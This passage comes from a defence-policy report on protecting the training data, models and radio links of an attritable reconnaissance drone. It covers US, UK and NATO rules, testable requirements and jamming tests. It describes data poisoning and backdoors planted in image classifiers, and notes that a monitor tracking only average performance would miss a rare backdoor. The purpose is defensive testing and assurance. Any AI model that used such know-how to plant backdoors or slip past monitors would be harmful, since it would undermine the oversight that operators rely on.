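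Even ε = 8 lowers accuracy substantially. In *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) reached 81.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 at that setting without outside data, up from a previous best of 71.7 per cent. The undefended models in Han and colleagues' poisoning tests scored 94.9 per cent on CIFAR-10. The networks differ, so the gap of about 13 points is only a rough estimate of the accuracy lost.

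For the Dunlin, the trade is probably not worthwhile. The loss of accuracy is a problem, but a larger one is that the guarantee covers only one recording at a time. If the archive has 40 recordings of a new radar, the factor for all of them together is e^(40ε), or about 2 × 10¹⁷ with ε = 1. No method can let the classifier recognise the radar while hiding that the owner knows about it. If that knowledge is too sensitive to reveal, the radar should not be in a model flown on an attritable aircraft.

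### Protection on cheap and expensive aircraft

Protection is a much larger share of the price of a cheap drone than of an expensive one. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech* puts the cost of a Russian machine-vision module at $120 to $150, about a third of the price of a conventional first-person-view attack drone, which a pilot steers by its video. A $50 security chip would add about 12 per cent to the price of such a drone, which is roughly $400, but 1 per cent or less to the price of a Hornet, which Euromaidan Press estimates at $5,000 to $12,000. The chip's cost would be negligible on a large reconnaissance aircraft, whose owner could also afford tamper-resistant enclosures and certified encryption equipment.

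The Jetson Orin supports secure boot and storage encryption, so the Molniya's builders could probably have protected its files without buying another part. But they would have had to set up and manage keys for every aircraft, and a mistake could have left a drone unable to start. For a workshop that builds drones in large numbers, this work may be a bigger obstacle than the price of a chip.

Cheap aircraft are also harder to protect as a fleet because more of them are lost. If all of them carry the same weights, an opponent has to defeat the protection on only one. Suppose the protection fails on 5 per cent of captured aircraft, perhaps because a tamper sensor broke or a technician skipped a step. After 20 captures, the chance that at least one copy of the weights has leaked is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Protection that is good enough for an expensive aircraft lost once in ten years would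 fail a fleet of Dunlins within months.

### Carrying less

For a cheap fleet, keeping data off the aircraft is therefore often better than guarding it more heavily. The Dunlin could start recording only after it crosses the front line, which keeps its launch site out of the video. It could also return to a landing point some distance from the unit, so the mission plan does not contain the unit's position.

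The Dunlin can also carry a smaller emitter library. Of the 400 entries, perhaps 60 describe emitters that it might meet on a given flight, and the rest can be left out. Emitter names, and any notes on how intelligence staff obtained an entry, can stay on the ground. The aircraft then reports "type 17", and the ground station looks up the meaning. Analysts have to identify emitters missing from the reduced library later, as they do with any other unknown signal.

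Sensitive information is harder to remove from a model. The owner can train a separate detector for attritable aircraft without the most sensitive recordings, but that detector will miss more, and the owner will have to test and update two detectors instead of one.

Trimming the data too closely to a mission can itself reveal information. If the Dunlin carries a terrain map of only the corridor it will fly along, anyone who can read the map can see the route. A map of the whole region takes more storage but hides the route. Likewise, a library cut to 60 entries shows which radars the owner expects in that area. The unit could add irrelevant entries, or use one reduced library for the whole front and change it on a fixed schedule, so that its contents do not depend on any one mission.

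## Turning threats into requirements that can be checked

The Dunlin's owner probably buys the aircraft from one company, its radio from another and many of its labels from a third. The owner cannot watch everything these companies do, so it needs requirements and tests that show whether the companies met them.

### Guidance, rules, contracts and evidence

The ten data-security practices from the NSA and its partners are guidance, so a drone maker can ignore them without breaking the law. A binding rule imposes a duty, but often only on officials. An American military directive, for example, binds the Department of Defense but not the company that sells it a drone. The company takes on the duty when it agrees to a contract that includes it. Evidence of compliance, such as a test report or an audit of the company's signing records, shows that it did what the contract requires.

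A signed contract is weak evidence that a supplier meets the security requirements in it. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* describes companies that accepted earlier Pentagon security clauses without investing the time and money to understand and meet them.

### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous weapons, which select targets themselves, and semi-autonomous ones. It requires developers to make any AI in these weapons resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing". Its definition of failure lists jamming, spoofing, decoys and supply-chain infiltration among the possible causes. Before troops receive most autonomous weapons, three senior officials must verify that tests covered possible enemy action and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct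 unintended behaviour.

The directive has no clause specifically on training data, although its requirement for auditable data sources could cover provenance records. It sets no numerical limits and instead directs several offices to develop standards and testable requirements.

None of this applies to the Dunlin, because the directive excludes unarmed platforms. If the Dunlin passed its coordinates straight to an attack drone, officials might treat the pair as one weapon system, but the text is unclear on this. The Dunlin could also be exempt from the Pentagon's 2011 encryption instruction if it weighs less than 20 pounds. A small reconnaissance drone that helps to choose targets may therefore be subject to fewer binding rules than the weapon that uses its reports.

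The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an updated version of the directive by 3 September. No public report of a new version had appeared by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest publicly available.

### The 2026 defence authorisation act

Congress addressed AI security in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. One provision, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the defence department 180 days to adopt a cybersecurity policy for AI. The policy must address threats including model tampering, model extraction and supply-chain attacks. The department also had to report to Congress by 31 August 2026 on how well its existing practices work.

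In AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), Congress ordered a security framework covering data poisoning, insider threats, tampering and theft. The framework applies to model weights and the data used in development as well as to finished software. The department must then change its contract rules to make suppliers follow the framework.

Section 1513 requires a progress report to Congress by mid-June 2026 but sets no deadline for the framework. Neither provision requires the department to publish what it produces. A company that labels pictures for the Dunlin might therefore learn its duties only when they appear in a contract.

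These requirements would probably enter contracts through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which assesses how well contractors protect certain regulated data. The Pentagon finalised it in autumn 2025 and is expected to apply it to the whole defence industry, according to Mondaq's *CMMC for AI?*. The certification currently focuses mainly on keeping information secret, so a labelling company could pass the assessment and still deliver wrong labels.

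WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a separate framework for assessing AI models, due by June 2027, with standards for performance, testing and security. For fiscal 2027, the House Armed Services Committee has proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for deploying models rapidly, though neither was law when the committee published the proposals.

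### The military's risk-management process

Computer systems on American military networks need a security authorisation. Under the Risk Management Framework, engineers choose security controls, assessors test them, and a senior official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. In September 2025 the department announced a successor that relies more on automation and continuous monitoring. Both processes are general, so whether they catch altered labels depends on the controls engineers choose. The Army's exemption for small drones would probably not cover the Dunlin, so an American owner would still need an authorisation.

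The White House memorandum ordered two new documents by 3 October 2026, one setting baseline security practices for AI and the other standard methods for testing it. The memorandum defines AI security to include "data pipelines and labeling systems". Officials were to review both documents before any publication, and the test methods may be classified.

Rules also need people to apply them. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Pentagon's responsible-AI programme in *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026). It found that the office in charge had problems with collaboration and staffing while the department reported 378 uses of AI. Officials acknowledged that projects do not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report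 shows* (2026).

### British, European and civil rules

In the British defence ministry's Joint Service Publications, Part 1 contains rules that staff must follow and Part 2 contains guidance. Part 1 of JSP 936, the publication on dependable AI, dates from November 2024. It requires defence organisations to name senior officers responsible for AI, but leaves each project to set measurable limits on poisoned data or jamming.

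NATO's six principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, closely resemble the American ones. They call for testing and assurance throughout a system's life but do not mention poisoning or jamming. The European Defence Agency's 2025 white paper on trustworthy military AI makes non-binding recommendations. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

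Civil aviation authorities approach the problem through safety. The EU's aviation safety agency has published guidance on documenting how developers collect, label and prepare training data, but it is written for civil flying. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed rules, called Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight. Morgan writes in the trade article *Cybersecurity and Data Integrity* that manufacturers would have to provide evidence that their drones resist satellite spoofing and link hijacking. A civil drone that loses its position can usually land, but a Dunlin that lands in enemy territory loses its data.

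| Document | Who must act | Training data | Electronic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Defence officials, for weapon systems | Indirectly | Yes |
| Section 1512 | Defence Department | Not by name | Not by name |
| Section 1513 | Defence Department, then suppliers | Yes | Not by name |
| White House memorandum | National security agencies | Yes, through its definitions | Not by name |
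| CMMC | Suppliers with regulated data | Mainly secrecy | No |
| JSP 936 | British defence staff | No measurable limit | No measurable limit |
| NATO principles | Member states, by political commitment | Not by name | Not by name |
| Proposed Part 108 | Civil operators and manufacturers | No | Spoofing and link hijacking |

No document in the table explicitly covers both poisoned training data and electronic attack, so the Dunlin's owner has to combine the two in its own contract.

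### From a slogan to a requirement

"The data shall be secure" is useless in a contract, because no test could show that a supplier had failed to meet it. Sheh and colleagues offer a better start by advising users to identify what they want to protect, from whom, and what the damage might be. A contract also needs a measurable limit, a test, and the conditions under which the protection must work.

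Consider the spoofer that made the Dunlin report two trucks 800 metres too far east. The asset is the position in each report. The attacker is a crew on the ground with one transmitter and no access to the aircraft or its keys. The crew can shift the satellite position by up to 5 metres a second. If the owner has added map matching, the conditions might be daylight, no cloud below the aircraft, and land that the stored map covers. A limit of 200 metres might be reasonable if operators can still find a truck at that distance. The requirement then reads:

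*When one ground transmitter shifts the satellite position by up to 5 metres a second, in daylight and below cloud over mapped land, the aircraft shall mark its reports as doubtful before their error exceeds 200 metres, in at least 95 per cent of attacks. It shall do so in at most 5 per cent of flights without an attack.*

The last sentence is necessary because an aircraft that marked every report as doubtful would meet the rest of the requirement perfectly.

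The 95 per cent figure determines how much testing the owner needs. An aircraft that detected exactly 95 per cent of attacks would have a 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 per cent, chance of detecting 59 in a row. If the Dunlin detects all 59, the owner can therefore be about 95 per cent confident that it meets the limit. The attacks must vary in direction, speed and place, since detecting 59 copies of one attack would show only that the aircraft detects that attack.

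Even a good aircraft will often fail this test. One that detects 99 per cent of attacks has only a 55 per cent chance of detecting all 59. The owner could instead run 34 more attacks, for a total of 93, and allow one miss. That gives the same confidence and raises the good aircraft's chance of passing to 76 per cent.

### Eight requirements for the Dunlin

All the numbers below are illustrative. A real owner would choose them from its own estimates of the threat and the damage.

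| Asset | Attacker and condition | Limit | Control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training archive | Intruder can change any file but lacks the signing key | Training never starts on an altered recording or label | Signed hash tree that includes labels | 200 planted changes, all found |
| Labels | Dishonest labeller mislabels 300 pictures of one vehicle type | Owner identifies the labeller before training in 95% of cases | Hidden test pictures of every type | 59 rehearsals without a miss |
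| Field recordings | Opponent transmits decoy signals during flights | No new emitter type enters training without confirmation from another kind of sensor | Quarantine and provenance records | Audit of every new type since the last release |
| Model updates | Poisoned data lowers accuracy on one emitter type by 10 percentage points | The update reaches no aircraft | Separate regression test for each type | 20 deliberately damaged models, all blocked |
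| Reported position | One ground spoofer, daylight, mapped land | Warning before a 200-metre error in 95% of attacks; false warnings on at most 5% of flights | Map matching and inertial checks | 59 attacks and 59 ordinary flights without an error |
| Reports home | Jammer 100 times as strong as the aircraft's signal at the receiver | 95% of 200-byte reports arrive within 10 seconds | Spread signal; text before pictures | 59 separate jamming runs without a late report |
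| Orders | Opponent alters, repeats or delays recorded orders | The aircraft accepts none, even after a restart | Authentication tags, saved counters, expiry times | 10,000 such orders on a test bench, none accepted |
| Models and emitter library | Technicians hold a switched-off aircraft for 30 days without its keys | They can read neither | Encrypted storage; part of the key disappears at power-off | Independent laboratory examines three aircraft for 30 days |

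The tests for the archive and the orders take little effort and are convincing, because software can run them overnight and the controls behave the same way every time. The capture test is less conclusive. A laboratory that fails to read the models in 30 days has shown only that its own methods failed, and a state with better equipment might succeed.

The audit of field recordings can show that somebody confirmed an unfamiliar radar, but not that the confirmation was right.

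If the owner demands quick erasure after capture, the supplier may deliver an aircraft that also erases its data during a hard landing at its home base. Each limit on missed attacks therefore needs a matching limit on false alarms, as in the spoofing requirement.

### The National Academies study and what followed

The table doesn't require the models to be free of backdoors, because no supplier could prove it. In a 2023 study of AI testing for the US Air Force, the National Academies similarly concluded that testers cannot try every trigger, so other measures are needed. Developers should make backdoors hard to plant, and software should monitor the model in use for signs of poor performance. Testers can then plant a backdoor, trigger it and check whether the monitor detects it.

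The Dunlin's owner could do this with a copy of the image detector that stops recognising trucks whenever an orange tarpaulin is in the image. If the monitor compares the camera with the thermal sensor, it should detect trucks disappearing from one and not the other. However, the committee recommended monitors mainly against attacks that degrade performance overall. A backdoor that hid one rare launcher on one flight would barely change average performance, so a monitor that measured only the average would miss it.

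The committee judged that the first and most important risk was an adversary exploiting ordinary software weaknesses to reach the data or the model, and that such threats frequently outweigh the newer attacks on learning. It recommended strong network defences and red teams that work closely with the official testers. It also defined AI corruption broadly enough to include accidents, such as fog that distorts a sensor's input. This definition is practical for testing because the owner needs to know about a failure whether an opponent or the weather caused it.

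In 2023 the committee expected attacks on AI to develop quickly, followed by more comprehensive defences and consistent classifications, as happened with network attacks in the early 2000s. NIST's taxonomy and the grades of evidence in MITRE's ATLAS now provide those classifications. DARPA's SABER programme is assembling the kind of red team the committee wanted. Congress has also made poisoning a subject for contract rules.

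Testing institutions have changed more slowly. GAO found that the Pentagon had not fully built leading practices into its weapon-testing policies. It argued that doing so could help testers inform development early instead of reacting to finished products.

The Pentagon's independent test office also oversees few of the fastest programmes. It received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand that oversight, but by February 2026 its list included 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on one accelerated route. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports these figures from a GAO audit. The military services run tests too, but about 86 per cent of these programmes lack the test office's independent check.

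### Testing where jamming is restricted

Two rows of the requirements table, on reported position and reports home, require spoofing or jamming in the open air. This is hard to arrange in peacetime because the signals travel beyond the test range. A satellite navigation signal reaches the ground with a power of about 10⁻¹⁶ watts. In free space, a 1-watt jammer on the same frequency delivers about 200 times that power to an airliner 100 kilometres away. Receivers can tolerate some interference, but regulators have good reason to be careful about allowing these tests.

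Engineers often inject false signals into the receiver by cable instead. This is safe and repeatable, and it suits early tests of the spoofing requirement. But the cable bypasses the antenna, so the test omits how the aircraft's wings and body block signals as it turns. A test in a shielded chamber includes the antenna, but the chamber is too small for a real flight, and the camera has no moving landscape to compare with the map.

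Using a weak jammer nearby in place of a strong one far away changes the test too. The Dunlin receives the same jamming power from a 1-watt jammer at 2 kilometres as from a 100-watt jammer at 20 kilometres. If the aircraft then flies 1 kilometre towards the jammer, the power from the near one quadruples, while the power from the distant one would rise by only 11 per cent. The software may seem to recover well only because the aircraft has flown out of the weak jammer's reach.

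Permission to test may also cover only a narrow band. A test limited to 20 megahertz would cover about 2 per cent of the range that drone links in Ukraine now use. It would produce few recordings for the signal classifier, leaving gaps in its training data.

A trial in Alaska in June 2025 exposed problems that companies had missed. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, invited five companies to fly drones and radio prototypes against simulated jammers for four days. *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025) reports that most of the companies had never flown their systems outside a laboratory before. The systems struggled at first to follow routes and hold targets, but several had improved by the end. Both jamming and immature technology caused trouble, and the trial's results cannot separate their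 effects.

Most small commercial firms have no access to such a range. A test that interferes with satellite navigation or communications needs approval from the Pentagon, the FAA and the Federal Communications Commission. In summer 2025 the innovation unit set up a Range Strike Group to identify these obstacles and recommend changes. The group was still defining the problem that July. The White House memorandum of June 2026 called for an AI test range in a plan for computing resources, but made it subject to funding and did not mention jamming.

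Short visits to a range also limit what the owner can prove. Four days with ten flights a day give 40 flights. If the aircraft passes every one, the owner can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 7 per cent. The owner can add thousands of runs by cable and in simulation, then use the flights to check those results. If cable tests predict a warning after 50 metres of error and the flights produce one after 150, the owner should trust the flights and correct the simulation.

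### Strict requirements, speed and cost

In a letter to the defence secretary a week after the White House memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) argued for strictness, warning that rapidly rewriting Directive 3000.09 could endanger American and allied troops. Gallego also asked how the department would reduce the risk if it compressed testing or curtailed commanders' judgement. The 2023 directive already lets the deputy defence secretary waive the senior reviews for urgent military need. Congress included a provision on notification of such waivers in the 2026 authorisation act (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*).

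Strict requirements also make sense because all 30 Dunlins share the same models, and so would share any flaw in them. If troops rely on the reports, such a flaw could have serious consequences even though the airframes are cheap.

The case for fast approval is that delay leaves aircraft flying with models that the opponent already knows how to fool. In September 2026 the defence secretary proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to get cheap drones into service faster, and planners want it to begin operating by October 2027. Its approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. That means making an opponent spend more to destroy an aircraft than the aircraft cost, so expensive security works against this aim.

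Congress wrote both concerns into section 1513. Security must be proportional to the risk, and the defence secretary must weigh the benefits of new contract requirements against how much they would slow AI development. The law gives no formula, but one approach is to compare the aircraft a trial would save with those lost while waiting for it. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault that would lose 20 Dunlins, and a trial always finds it. The trial saves two aircraft on average. If the unit loses one extra aircraft for each day it keeps the old model, a one-day trial is worthwhile and a three-day trial is not. The losses from a faulty update and from delay are both hard to estimate in war, and the answer changes if a faulty update could also lead troops to attack civilians.

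Fleet size matters just as much. A $600,000 test programme adds $20,000 to each of 30 Dunlins, but only $60 to each of 10,000 attack drones. The usual objection, that testing costs too much for cheap aircraft, is therefore strongest for small fleets and for tests that the owner must repeat after every update.

Owners can share some of that cost. The Pentagon planned a searchable "Blue List" of approved drone parts and suppliers with performance ratings, according to Fox News' *Hegseth tears up red tape, orders Pentagon to begin drone surge*. If a radio has already passed the replay test, manufacturers need not each repeat it. They would still have to test the radio inside their own aircraft, because a restart or a badly placed antenna can undo a protection that worked in a bench test.

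The Pentagon's guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software", in force since 8 September 2026, sets procedures for AI-assisted software development (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Faster programming will make testing a larger part of the delay, because an update that takes an hour to write may still wait a week for a test range.

The owner can avoid much of the conflict by matching the tests to the change. For weapons, Directive 3000.09 similarly calls for automated tools, where feasible, to check that changes have not degraded critical safety features. It also calls for extra tests for new operating states, and for a new senior review only when a weapon differs substantially from the approved version. For the Dunlin, a new emitter library would need a signature check and a bench test, which take minutes. A retrained signal classifier would also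 need the regression tests and a trial on three aircraft. Only a change to the navigation software or the antenna would require retesting the aircraft at the jamming range.

Under such a scheme, the owner can require signatures, message counters and encrypted storage on every aircraft, even the cheapest, because these add seconds to an update and little to the price. The owner has more reason to compromise on flight tests. For an urgent update, it might accept 20 spoofing attacks detected without a miss instead of 59. That result supports a detection rate of only about 86 per cent, so the release record should give that figure and a date for completing the other 39 tests.
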